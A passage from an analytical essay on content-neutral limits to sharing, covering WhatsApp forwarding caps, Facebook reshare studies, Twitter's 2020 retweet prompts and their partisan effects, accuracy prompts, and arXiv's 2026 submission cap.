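Liu and colleagues compared chains of messages by the caste, religion, income, education and age of the person who started them, and found no significant differences in breadth or depth. Messages from Muslims spread to an estimated 2.75 new groups at each step, and messages from Hindus to 2.78. A uniform limit on forwarding would therefore probably affect senders of these different backgrounds about equally, though the averages could hide other differences, such as between activists of different parties.

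### Deep reshares on Facebook

Unlike WhatsApp, Facebook can read the posts on its main platform and compare how far different kinds travel. In *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook’s Own Research*, Kantrowitz (2021) reported an internal study which found that a post seen through a share of a share was four times as likely to be misinformation as a typical photo or link seen on Facebook. After a few more reshares, it was five to ten times as likely, and deep reshares seen in India were twenty times as likely.

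In the study, 38% of views of links containing misinformation and 65% of views of photos containing misinformation came after two reshares. By comparison, about 20% of views of posts from Facebook Pages, the public profiles of organisations and public figures, came after two or more reshares.

A depth cap like the one the Center for Humane Technology wanted would therefore reduce the reach of Pages less than that of false posts. It also would not affect 62% of the views of false links.

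Facebook's staff also expected civic misinformation to fall by 30% to 50% if the company stopped ranking civic and health posts with Downstream Share MSI, the score that favoured posts likely to be reshared. Without a matching figure for accurate civic posts, it is unclear whether the change would reduce misinformation more than other civic content. If accurate posts also fell by 40%, people would see less civic content overall, but about the same share of it would be false.

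Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to all posts, according to a news report in a hearing record published by the U.S. Congress (2021). Facebook's violence-prevention team planned an experiment that did cover all posts. It would have applied each of three measures to 1% of users in most of the highest-priority At-Risk Countries, with another 1% as a control group. The results could have shown how much the change limited useful posts.

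### Four false posts and ninety-six others

Most of what a depth cap stops may be harmless, even if deep reshares are four times as likely to be false as posts overall. If 1% of all posts are false, then 4% of deep reshares are, so a cap that stops 100 deep reshares stops 4 false posts and 96 others.

The same cap looks much better when judged by the share of each kind of content it stops. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 photo views are of false photos. According to Facebook's study, 65 of those 100 come after two reshares. If false photos account for 4% of all photo views at that depth, the total there is 1,625 (65 ÷ 0.04), of which 1,560 are views of other photos. A cap at that depth would stop 65% of the views of false photos and about 16% of the views of other photos. For links, the same calculation gives 38% and about 9%.

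A supporter of the cap can correctly say that it stops most views of false photos and leaves 84% of views of other photos alone. An opponent can also correctly say that, because false photos are rare, the cap stops 24 views of harmless photos for every view of a false one.

More generally, let *p* be the false share of all posts, *q* the false share of the posts a limit removes, and *r* the fraction of all posts it removes. The limit then removes a fraction *rq*/*p* of false posts and *r*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) of other posts. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the selectivity:

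[*q*/(1 − *q*)] ÷ [*p*/(1 − *p*)]

With *p* = 1% and *q* = 4%, the selectivity is about 4.1. A value of 1 means the limit removes true and false posts in equal proportion, and a value below 1 means it raises the share of posts that are false. Because *r* cancels out, selectivity doesn't measure how much a limit removes. A limit that deleted one deep reshare, chosen at random, would be as selective as one that deleted them all.

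The number of harmless posts lost for each false one is (1 − *q*)/*q*, which varies greatly from place to place. If 1% of posts in India were false, the twentyfold figure would mean that 20 of every 100 deep reshares were false, so a cap would stop four harmless posts for each false one. De Freitas Melo and colleagues cite a Brazilian fact-checking agency's finding that only 10% of the 61 most-shared images in political WhatsApp groups were true. The rest were presumably not all false, since fact-checkers also rate images as misleading or unverifiable. But in groups like these, even a crude limit on the most popular images would stop few true ones.

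Facebook's objection that limiting reshares is too "blunt" is therefore stronger where falsehood is rare. The figures may also overstate how much more likely deep reshares are to be false than other posts. If fact-checkers mostly examine posts that have already spread widely, they miss many false posts that hardly spread.

### Three months without reshares

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, tested a far more drastic measure. Working with Meta during the 2020 American election, they removed every reshared post, whether from a friend, a group or a Page, from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen users. A control group kept its normal feeds. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

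Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that 193,880 people, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation, agreed to take part in the studies. According to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, only 7,730 became full participants. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and the group shown no reshares spent 64% more, so removing reshares cut time on the platform by about 5%.

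People whose feeds had no reshares saw much less political news. They clicked and reacted less, and clicked on partisan news less often. Posts from friends fell by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed, while posts from groups rose by 8 points and posts from Pages by 2.

Guess and colleagues report that the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by "nearly a third", in an article quoted by the R Street Institute. Iyer gives a larger fall, from 6.2% to 2.5%, but the quoted figure is more reliable because it comes from the article itself.

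The fall of a third gives a rough estimate of selectivity, because reshares made up about a quarter of what people saw in their feeds. Suppose a feed of 1,000 posts contains 250 reshares, and 30 of the 1,000 posts (3%) come from untrustworthy sources. If the feed without reshares has 2% from such sources, the 750 original posts include 15 of them, and the other 15 are reshares. Removing all reshares therefore removes half of the posts from untrustworthy sources and about a quarter of the others, a selectivity of about 2. This assumes that the posts Facebook used to fill the gaps resembled the original posts already there. It makes sense that the figure is lower than for deep reshares, since most reshares have not travelled far.

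Removing reshares looks less selective when the comparison is with political news alone. According to a passage that Iyer quotes, reshares help people find reliable political news and, "to a somewhat lesser degree", content from untrustworthy sources. If so, removing them filtered out reliable political news at least as effectively as unreliable content. The measure looks selective mainly because the broader comparison includes birthday photos and recipes, which people are less likely to see through a reshare.

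Participants also knew less about the news at the end. This effect was clear within the sample, but Guess and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero after weighting the results to represent Facebook's users. They found no significant effect on polarisation, trust in the media, confidence in political institutions, belief that the election was legitimate or support for political violence. Participants were also no better at judging whether factual claims were accurate. So there is some evidence that people lost true information and none that they held fewer false beliefs.

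Removing reshares cut the feed's share of content from politically like-minded sources and from sources on the other side by nearly the same proportion, just under 5%. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 51.1% of the feed, and sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 19.7%. The change therefore didn't tilt feeds further toward people's own side, though the comparison doesn't show whether the left or the right lost more readers.

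The experiment is a poor test of a depth cap because it removed all reshares, including articles that a cousin, for example, had shared directly. Guess and colleagues note that the long chains people associate with viral posts are rare. A cap at two reshares would still allow the cousin's article, so it should reduce people's knowledge of the news less than removing all reshares did. The experiment also gave publishers little reason to change, as did the one on untrustworthy sources.

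Meta's involvement is another reason for caution, though it doesn't invalidate the studies. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who monitored the project, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, but he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested a more precise method, which removed only posts from untrustworthy sources, but it did not measurably change attitudes either. Unless a study finds that the two methods affect beliefs differently, the choice between them has to rest mainly on what people see and who decides.

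### Why false posts travel in long chains

A platform's other rules can affect how much more false posts rely on long chains of sharing than true posts do. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2024) traced how posts spread during the 2020 election. Misinformation relied on a small number of active users who passed it from person to person in long chains, while most other content spread mainly through Pages that broadcast to many followers at once. The researchers suggest this was because Facebook aimed its penalties for misinformation mostly at Pages and groups, which left ordinary users as the easier route.

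If that explanation is right, depth caps reduce falsehood more than other content partly because of content moderation. If a platform stopped penalising Pages for misinformation, false posts might move back to Pages, where they could reach a million followers at depth zero. The same cap would then stop mostly harmless posts. This should worry supporters who hope to replace moderators with depth caps.

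People who spread falsehoods for money or votes can also adapt to the cap by posting the same picture from fifty accounts instead of relying on a chain of fifty reshares, just as Brazilians re-sent saved pictures as new messages. So if selectivity is measured at four before a cap exists, it will probably be four or lower a year later.

### Counting falsehoods without policing posts

View and forwarding counts give *r*, the fraction removed, but not *p* or *q*. Someone has to judge the content of a sample of messages to estimate *p* and *q*, and with them the limit's selectivity.

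A sample of moderate size can be enough. Suppose fact-checkers examine 1,000 deep reshares and 1,000 posts drawn from the whole platform, and find 40 false posts in the first sample and 10 in the second. The best estimate is that deep reshares are four times as likely to be false, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to eight. That is precise enough to show that a limit on deep reshares would affect false posts disproportionately, but not to choose between a depth cap of two and one of three. The difference between Facebook's fourfold and twentyfold figures suggests that the platform would need a separate sample for each country or language. It would also need new samples as people adapt.

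Checking a sample leaves everyone's posts in place, but somebody must define misinformation, and the result may depend on the definition. The fact-checker in Uttar Pradesh used definitions from Facebook's published standards. A different checker might have classed some of the 116 items of propaganda as ordinary politics, or some of the religious messages as false. A platform could reduce this problem by having several people with different politics label the same sample and publishing how the selectivity changes with the labels.

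A sample of messages is harder to get on an encrypted service. Fact-checkers run tiplines where WhatsApp users can send messages they doubt, but tiplines can't show how common falsehood is because people send in what already looks suspicious. Messages that users donate to researchers are better, although people may hold back groups they want to keep private. WhatsApp could ask a random sample of users to donate messages before and after it next changes its forwarding limit, which would test the change directly without weakening anyone else's encryption.

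## Do share prompts slow all users equally?

A forwarding limit stops everyone at the same number of forwards, but users can carry on after seeing a share prompt, so how much a prompt slows a post depends on who is sharing it. Twitter introduced two prompts in 2020, and the second gave researchers a rare chance to compare how liberals and conservatives respond.

### Asking people to open the article

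In June 2020 Twitter began testing a read-first prompt on Android phones, Nieman Lab (2020) reported. When users went to retweet an article they had not opened, the app asked whether they would like to open it first. They could still retweet the article without opening it.

Twitter released results that September. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%, according to TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* (2020). Some people opened the article and then decided not to retweet it.

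Those percentages don't show how many people went on sharing articles they had not opened. If 30 out of every 100 had opened the article before the prompt existed, a rise of 33% would bring that to about 40, and the other 60 would still have seen only the headline. People may also open an article without reading it, and those who do read a false article may believe it more strongly as a result. The figures also don't show whether the prompt reduced sharing of false articles more than sharing of true ones.

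To apply the rule, Twitter only had to know whether the user had recently clicked the link. *Are you sure you want to share that?* (2020) quotes the company's explanation that it would check only for clicks on Twitter, so people who had read the article in print or on the newspaper's website got the prompt too. A subscriber who reads a newspaper in its own app would therefore see the prompt more often than someone who finds all their news on Twitter, even though the subscriber may read more carefully.

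In October, shortly before the presidential election, some Republicans accused Twitter of aiming the prompt at them. One widely noticed claim was that it appeared only on posts about Joe Biden and fracking. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2020) found that it appeared for all users who were about to retweet an item they had not opened. Republican lawmakers also complained that only articles from right-wing outlets triggered it, but a Reuters fact-check found otherwise, according to The Daily Tar Heel (2020), a student newspaper.

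Because the rule was neutral, outsiders could check this quickly by trying to retweet unopened articles from both sides. But they would need data on a great many users to find out whether the prompt changed both sides' behaviour equally.

### From retweets to quote tweets

A retweet passes a post on unchanged, while a quote tweet adds the user's own comment. From 20 October 2020, Twitter sent users who pressed the retweet button to the quote tweet screen and encouraged them to comment. If they wrote nothing, the post was still shared as an ordinary retweet, so ignoring the prompt took little more than another tap. Twitter acknowledged that this added "some extra friction" and hoped people would think about why they were amplifying a post.

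In November, Twitter (2020) reported that retweets had fallen by 23% and quote tweets had risen by 26%, but the two combined had fallen by 20%. The rise in quote tweets offset little of the fall in retweets because quote tweets were rare to begin with. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected 543 million retweets and quote tweets about the 2020 election for *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, and only 6.83% were quote tweets.

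At that rate, 1,000 shares would consist of 932 retweets and 68 quote tweets. After the change there would be about 718 retweets and 86 quote tweets, or 804 shares in all, which matches the 20% fall that Twitter reported. Twitter found that 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. So for every 196 shares that disappeared, Twitter gained about five quote tweets with at least 25 characters.

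Twitter nevertheless said the change had slowed misleading information "by virtue of an overall reduction in the amount of sharing". That is probably true, but the reduction would also have slowed accurate information. On 16 December the company restored the ordinary retweet button, explaining that the prompt had not led people to add more context. It did not mention any difference between political sides.

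### Liberal outlets lost more

A difference had shown up within days, however. *Revealed* (Swindells, 2020), an analysis for the British magazine *New Statesman*, compared tweets by Joe Biden and Donald Trump before and after 20 October. Both candidates' average retweets fell, but Biden's fell by a larger proportion. Two tweets Biden posted before the change each received more than a million likes, and nothing he posted just afterwards came close. The analysis covered only a few dozen tweets from each candidate in each period, though, and one or two viral posts can shift an average of so few.

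In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) analysed over 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets of the outlets' posts fell by more than 15% on average just after the change. Using another organisation's classification of the outlets' political slant, they found that retweets fell by around 20% for liberal outlets and only 5% for conservative ones.

Suppose a liberal and a conservative outlet each get 1,000 retweets a day. After the change, the liberal outlet gets 800 and the conservative one gets 950. The liberal outlet's share of the total drops from 50% to about 46%, even though every user has the same button and nobody at Twitter has read either outlet's posts.

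Ershov and Morales also found that visits from Twitter to the outlets' sites fell after the change, with a disproportionate drop for liberal outlets.

Whether this made Twitter less balanced depends on the baseline. By Li and colleagues' classification, left-leaning users made 60% of the retweets that could be linked to media outlets. If liberal outlets start with 2,000 retweets and conservative outlets with 1,000, the same percentage falls would reduce the liberal share from 67% to 63%, which is closer to an even split. That could be called an improvement if both sides should get equal attention, but Twitter had not set out to balance them, and it is not obvious why they should get equal attention if more users want to share one side's articles.

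A defender of the prompt could also say that it burdened everyone equally, since each user had to make the same extra tap, and that liberals chose to share less. This is a fair answer to a liberal user who complains, but a weaker one to a liberal newspaper that lost readers because of how its followers reacted to the prompt, or to people who would have seen the article if a friend had retweeted it.

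### How good is the comparison?

Twitter gave the prompt to everyone at about the same time. No group of users kept the old button, so Ershov and Morales had to compare retweets before and after the change. Comparing liberal outlets with conservative ones would cancel out anything that affected all outlets equally, but not an event that interested one side more. Such events are common in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, and the candidates held their final debate two days after the change.

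Ershov and Morales looked at tweets by university football teams and found that the change reduced retweets less for teams from mostly Republican counties than for teams from mostly Democratic ones. Campaign news can hardly explain why people would share fewer posts about football. A county's vote is only a rough guide to the politics of a team's fans, many of whom live elsewhere, but that would normally make a difference between the two groups look smaller, not create one.

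Other changes to Twitter are harder to rule out. On the same day, the company stopped recommending tweets "liked by" people a user followed. Sinan Aral, a professor at MIT, told Swindells that the changes would most hurt accounts with fewer followers, because they depend on other people sharing their posts. Trump had almost eight times as many followers as Biden, and that difference could explain the gap between the candidates even if their supporters reacted to the prompt in the same way.

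Ershov and Morales considered several other explanations for the gap between outlets, including differences between the outlets themselves, automated accounts, and the tone and likely virality of the tweets, and concluded that none accounted for it. They also found that, among individual users who shared news, conservatives changed their behaviour much less than liberals did. This is the most direct evidence that the two groups responded differently, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the prompt, because users who no longer see recommended posts have fewer posts to retweet. Twitter could have settled the matter by keeping the old button for a random 1% of users and comparing liberals and conservatives with and without the prompt.

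The prompt probably slowed liberals more than conservatives, but the reason is much less clear. Conservatives may have been more eager to share, like the committed campaigners whom small obstacles don't deter. Or they may have distrusted Twitter and ignored its advice, which is plausible because Republican politicians were accusing the company of bias over its other prompt that month. Ershov and Morales found that outlets' criticism of big technology companies did not explain the gap, but users can distrust a company without reading criticism of it in their newspaper.

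The reason for the gap matters to anyone designing a prompt today. A silent two-second delay would probably have had a similarly uneven effect if conservatives were keener to share, but it might have affected both sides about equally if they distrusted Twitter. In that case, the gap might even reverse on a platform that conservatives trust more than liberals do. X (formerly Twitter) may be such a platform, since its owner, Elon Musk, campaigned for Trump in 2024.

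### Less sharing, but not better sharing

Twitter had introduced the prompt to reduce misinformation, so Ershov and Morales also compared outlets by how factual their reporting was, again using outside ratings. Retweets of the less factual outlets fell no more than those of the others and, if anything, fell less.

The political gap may partly explain this. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024) reports that conservatives tended to share more low-quality news in several datasets from Twitter, Facebook and surveys. The pattern held even when a politically balanced group of ordinary people, rather than experts, rated the sources' quality.

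Suppose liberals and conservatives each share 1,000 articles, and 20 of the liberals' shares and 60 of the conservatives' are unreliable, which is 4% of the total. If the prompt stops 20% of the liberals' shares and 5% of the conservatives', regardless of the articles' quality, unreliable shares fall from 80 to 73 (16 from liberals and 57 from conservatives). But total shares fall from 2,000 to 1,750, so the unreliable proportion rises slightly, to 4.2%. The prompt's selectivity would be about 0.7.

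The ratings apply to whole outlets, so Ershov and Morales could have missed a fall in the sharing of particular false stories, since careless outlets also publish many accurate articles and good outlets make occasional mistakes. Still, a prompt that made people noticeably more careful should have reduced retweets of careless outlets more than retweets of good ones, and there is no sign of that difference.

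Before the same election, Facebook instead changed its ranking to make some content less visible. In an earlier working paper, Ershov and Morales (2021) found that this reduced sharing relatively more for less factual outlets, whereas Twitter's prompt reduced it relatively more for factual ones. The comparison favours Facebook's method if the aim is to reduce falsehood, but that method required the company to decide what to show less of.

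Targeting falsehood directly would also have affected Twitter's users unevenly. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* concludes that even politically neutral rules against misinformation should be expected to penalise conservatives more often, because of what they share. Twitter's prompt, in contrast, affected liberals more. To avoid both results, a company would have to adjust its measures by party, which would be much harder to defend than either.

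### A click, a warning and a fact-check

An experiment can separate the effects of different prompts in a way that Twitter's single change could not. During the 2022 midterm elections, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and asked whether they wanted to share one. Those who agreed went to Twitter to confirm the retweet. The economists randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups:

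- A control group went straight to the decision.
- A second group had to make one extra click to share.
- A third group saw a warning to think carefully and remember that a lot of false news circulates on social media.
- A fourth group learned that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had checked the two false tweets, and could follow a link to its findings.
- A fifth group first had to judge how accurate and how partisan each tweet was.

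The table applies the reported effects to the control group's sharing rates. The last column gives false tweets as a proportion of everything the group shared.

| Before sharing | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | False proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 30% | 48% |
| Extra click | 24.4% | about 30% | 45% |
| Warning about false news | 16.5% | 38.1% | 30% |
| Offer of a fact-check | 14.4% | 22.2% | 39% |
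| Questions about the tweets | 13.9% | about 30% | 32% |

The extra click is the nearest equivalent to Twitter's 2020 prompt, and it had the smallest effect. False sharing fell by 3.6 percentage points, but with about 700 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of four to five points, so the extra click may have had no effect.

About 55% of participants shared tweets when shown the warning, almost exactly the same as with the extra click, but far more of what they shared was true. Offering a fact-check reduced false sharing slightly more than the warning did, but it also discouraged people from sharing true tweets. A platform that earns money from activity would therefore have a reason to prefer the warning.

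Guriev and colleagues also modeled why people share political news. In the model, people want to persuade others, show which side they are on, and keep a reputation for being well informed. A prompt can change their beliefs about a tweet, remind them of their reputation, or make sharing more of a nuisance. The economists estimated that changes in belief explained almost none of the effects, even for the fact-checks. The warning worked mainly by making people think about how they would look if they shared something false, and it added little nuisance.

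The experiment's design probably makes the warning look more effective than it is. Participants chose one tweet from a set that was half true, so someone who had second thoughts about a false tweet could pick one of two true ones instead. On a real feed, the same person might share nothing. Falsehoods are also much rarer on most feeds than in this experiment, which leaves less room for a warning to improve what people share.

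### Reminders about accuracy

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes much larger trials of similar reminders to think about accuracy, shown as advertisements to 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users. Among Facebook users who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminder reduced the probability of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. If 1,000 such people would otherwise have shared a false story in that hour, 974 would still do so. The effect is small, though advertisements are cheap, and a reminder at the moment of sharing might work better than one that people scroll past.

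Researchers have disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on conservatives. Some from opposite sides of the argument therefore analysed the evidence together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants and ran the analysis in 70 different ways, so that the answer would not depend on one team's choices. In all 70, the prompts improved how well Republicans or conservatives distinguished true from false news when deciding what to share.

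The researchers did find that one common kind of prompt, which asks people to judge the accuracy of a single headline, worked less well on Republicans than on Democrats. But a smaller improvement is a much milder problem than the one Ershov and Morales found. If a reminder leads both sides to share a higher proportion of true news, neither side has to lose reach just because its supporters are more responsive, although the side that shares more falsehoods will probably lose more posts.

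### Quizzes on the platform's rules

Jahn and colleagues' proposal to combine friction with teaching is based on a simulation of a simple social network. Each time simulated users become active, they are equally likely to post something new or share something from their feed. They tend to share whatever is most engaging. Friction stops a fixed proportion of these shares at random. Users who encounter it may learn from it, and those who do start choosing posts by quality.

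Jahn and colleagues found that friction improved quality only when users learned from it. If every user who met the friction learned from it, stopping one share in ten raised average quality by more than a third. Stopping more than that did not help, because it also kept people who had learned to recognise good posts from sharing them.

The result for friction alone follows almost directly from how the model works. If the software stops shares at random and a post's appeal is unrelated to its quality, friction can't single out bad posts. The simulation does show that a plain prompt would be selective only if people hesitated more over bad posts, or if the people who hesitated were those who share more of them. Neither seems to have happened in Ershov and Morales's data. The simulated users also all respond to friction in the same way, so the model can't show what happens when one political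 side ignores it.

The benefit of learning also depends on the assumption that a prompt can teach people to recognise quality and that they will then act on it. Jahn and colleagues call the simulations preliminary, and their field experiment would test this assumption. In it, users about to share or like a post would sometimes have to answer a question about the platform's community standards. A Norwegian public broadcaster has used something similar in its comment section, where readers had to answer questions about an article.

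A quiz would probably slow users less evenly than a tap does. People who read slowly or use the platform in a second language need longer to answer and are more likely to fail. If failing blocks the post, the quiz becomes a small literacy test for taking part in public debate. Jahn and colleagues' experiment could measure this by recording who fails and who gives up, as well as what people share afterwards.

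### What a prompt gives up by mentioning truth

Most of the prompts that improved what people shared brought up accuracy. An extra click can be entirely content-neutral, but it gives people no particular reason to hold back a false post. A warning about false news does, and in doing so it shows them what the platform disapproves of.

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* describes its reminders as "content-neutral" because nobody has to fact-check individual claims to use them. The description is right in the sense that a platform can show the same reminder before every share without reading any posts. The rule is therefore neutral, even though its purpose is to reduce the sharing of one kind of content, misinformation.

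This seems a minor drawback for a private company. Hardly anyone will publicly defend sharing falsehoods, and users who see the reminder still decide for themselves what is false. Teaching community standards commits a platform to much more, because the standards also cover subjects its users disagree about, such as hate speech, and the platform has to mark one quiz answer as correct.

Leaving the decision to users also has a drawback, because a reminder can only favour what they believe, whether or not it is true. Someone who sincerely thinks that a vaccine causes infertility can stop, think about accuracy, and still share the claim. And if people hold back mainly to protect their reputation, as Guriev and colleagues found, a reminder's effect depends heavily on who will see the post. A false rumour could embarrass a user whose followers include sceptical colleagues, but it poses little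 risk to one whose followers all believe it already. The same reminder would then slow the first user and hardly affect the second, even if both belong to the same party.

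## Who sets the number, when it applies and who is exempt

A platform that adopts a plain numerical limit, with no mention of truth, must still decide what to count, where to set the limit, when and where it applies, whom to exempt, and how to judge whether it worked. It can't make those choices well without knowing something about who is speaking, and often about what they are saying.

### What arXiv counts

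arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before, or instead of, publishing them in a journal. Volunteer moderators check that each one meets basic scholarly standards. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send in two papers per calendar month across all subjects, and may have no more than three active submissions at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators restrained only submitters who were well above it. Now nobody is sure what a reasonable pace is. Boboris calls the policy "a stopgap" while arXiv works that out and improves its moderation tools.

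arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the 2026 batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 闻乐 (2026) recalls how little work a submission can now take. The researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write up an experiment that had never taken place, and needed 54 seconds.

arXiv counts submissions, not accepted papers, so a rejected paper uses up one of the month's two places. This suits the purpose of the limit, because rejecting a paper also takes a moderator's time. But it gives authors a reason to hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down, as Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, points out.

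arXiv also counts only the person who submits a paper and ignores the co-authors. Six researchers who write all their papers together can take turns and post twelve a month, while a mathematician who works alone can post two. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit in this way. Avasthi notes that paper mills, which churn out worthless papers, can do the same.

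Avasthi names several groups the limit will affect, including a lab with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anyone facing a conference deadline. The lab can probably cope by dividing the submissions among its members, but the student can't if they are the sole author of the chapters. The cap therefore burdens people who work alone the most, and they are not obviously the ones who overloaded the moderators. It may still slow paper mills somewhat. Since January, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one (Gault, 2026), so a mill can't create new submitters at will.

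### Counting authors, institutions or project leaders

arXiv could stop people taking turns by counting a paper against every author. Suppose a professor supervises five doctoral students, and each finishes a joint paper with the professor in the same month. Under the present rule, each student submits one paper and all five appear. If arXiv counted authors, the professor's allowance would run out after two papers, and three students would have to wait even though each had written only one. They could leave the professor's name off, but that would misstate who did the work.

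Large physics collaborations would fare even worse. Once a collaboration with thousands of members had posted two papers, none of those members could post anything else that month. CERN Courier reports that when arXiv punishes misconduct, it typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible for a paper's content, but it lets a team of thousands identify and sanction the member who posted without clearance. A cap on authors would need a similar exception, and arXiv would have to decide how big a team must be to qualify. People also sometimes list researchers as authors without their knowledge, so a stranger could use up someone's monthly allowance with two fabricated papers.

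Counting by institution would let universities choose which papers get posted. If a university could post 100 papers a month and its staff had written 150, it would have to pick 100, presumably by reading them or by ranking their authors. The selection would then depend on content even though arXiv's rule did not. A cap of 100 would also be generous for a college with 50 researchers but severe for a university with 5,000. People with no institution would need a separate rule.

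The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had a similar problem with grant applications and chose to limit them by project leader. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications a year from each leader, or principal investigator. It introduced the cap after some investigators submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, which it suspected they had done with the help of AI. An investigator who has reached the cap can't just have a colleague submit another application, because the colleague would have to lead the project and use up one of their own six. arXiv would find this rule harder to copy because papers, unlike grants, don't need a named leader. If arXiv counted only the lead author, a group could name whichever member was still under the cap.

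The counting period matters as well. arXiv's limit of two papers a month allows 24 a year, but a student with five thesis chapters needs three calendar months to post them. An annual limit of 24 would let the student post all five on one day, but it would also let a spammer submit 24 papers on New Year's Day, when few volunteers are likely to be working.

### Why two papers?

arXiv limited prolific submitters before October, but Gault reports that it left the decision to each moderator. A published number for everyone is fairer in one respect, since a moderator can no longer be stricter with authors whose work they dislike. arXiv has kept some discretion, however, because it may still ask a particular author to submit less.

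That a common limit is fair doesn't explain why arXiv set it at two. Avasthi argues that arXiv chose the number to fit the time its volunteers have, so a shortage of moderators now determines how much science people can share. That is probably right, but the shortage would have delayed some papers even without the limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

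Avasthi makes a stronger point about differences between subjects. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while those in other categories roughly doubled. A mathematician therefore faces a limit that arXiv adopted largely because of growth in another field. A separate limit for each subject would fit better, but arXiv would have to determine each paper's subject before counting it. An author who had reached the AI limit would also be tempted to file the next paper under statistics.

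A limit on each person also does not limit the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the new policy. If nobody exceeded the limit, at least 21,076 different people submitted something.

A hypothetical breakdown shows why the total could keep rising. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper each in a month, 2,500 submit two and 1,000 submit five, which makes 40,000 papers. A cap of two stops 3,000 of them, or 7.5%, if nobody evades it. At the growth rate since 2024, new submissions would make up for that in about three months. The October figure does not prove that the cap failed, since the total might have been higher without it. But a cap of two can't achieve much if most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers.

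Journals may soon have to set submission caps of their own. Lindebaum (2026), in *Journals should cap each author's submissions*, argues for limiting volume because nobody can police a ban on AI-written papers. This is a good reason to prefer a rule about quantity, since an editor can count papers but often can't tell who wrote them. But Lindebaum also wants journals to focus on authors' "unique voice", which editors can't judge without reading the papers.

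### Declaring a crisis

arXiv's cap applies all the time, but some limits need someone to switch them on. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes Facebook's slower ranking of fast-moving and deeply reshared posts as a measure for crises, to use in At-Risk Countries during "times of heightened tension". Someone has to decide that a country is at risk and that tension there is unusually high, and it is hard to see how they could do so without finding out what people in that country are saying.

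Facebook left the United States out of the experiment. Whether that favoured Americans depends on how one sees the limits, which could slow rumours that might stir up a mob but could also stop a post about a flood from spreading.

Facebook could have let software decide when to start slowing reshares, for example whenever the number in a country doubled within a day. No official or executive could then have delayed the limit or brought it forward for political reasons. However, this rule would have applied the limit during a cup final but not during a campaign of threats that built up over several weeks.

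The United States also had an emergency period, around the November 2020 election, when Facebook made the 63 temporary changes. Not all of them were content-blind, since their purpose was to reduce false claims about voter fraud. The changes also complicate the experiments carried out at the time. In a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues criticised an experiment that had compared Facebook's usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. They showed that the emergency changes had reduced misinformation in the usual feed during the experiment, so readers could have concluded that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation better than it does.

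Somebody also has to decide when the emergency is over. Haugen told the Senate that Facebook returned to its ordinary settings after the election because it wanted its growth back, and that it had to restore the emergency settings on 6 January 2021, when rioters attacked the US Capitol. The end date would have been hard to choose even for a company with no interest in growth, because the losing candidate was still disputing the results after the votes had been counted. A platform could reduce the suspicion that it picks convenient dates by announcing before the vote when its limits will start and the conditions for lifting them.

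### Who can block a change

According to *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo that a departing Facebook employee wrote in late 2020, the company's public policy and communications teams "often block changes when they see that they could harm powerful political actors". The public policy team handled relations with governments and also advised on the rules for posts and the design of algorithms.

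In one of its examples, from July 2020, someone vetoed a set of changes to how Facebook recommended groups. The stated worry was that certain producers would notice a drop in distribution and accuse Facebook of bias or of secretly hiding their posts during the election campaign. The memo also quotes Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, who wrote in May 2020 that the heads of local policy teams outside the United States generally came from the ruling party and rarely from disadvantaged ethnic groups, religions or castes. If Facebook consulted those people about when to slow reshares in a tense country, a government could gain influence over a limit that does not depend on content.

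This kind of review can bias the choice of a number even if every option is content-blind. Suppose engineers test two depth caps before an election. A cap of two reduces the governing party's views by 30% and the opposition's by 10%, while a cap of four reduces each party's views by 5%. The policy team chooses four, saying it wants to protect free expression. Four may well be the better choice, since it treats the parties more equally. But if the two parties' figures had been reversed, the same team might have accepted a cap of two, and this bias would be visible only in a record of the options it rejected.

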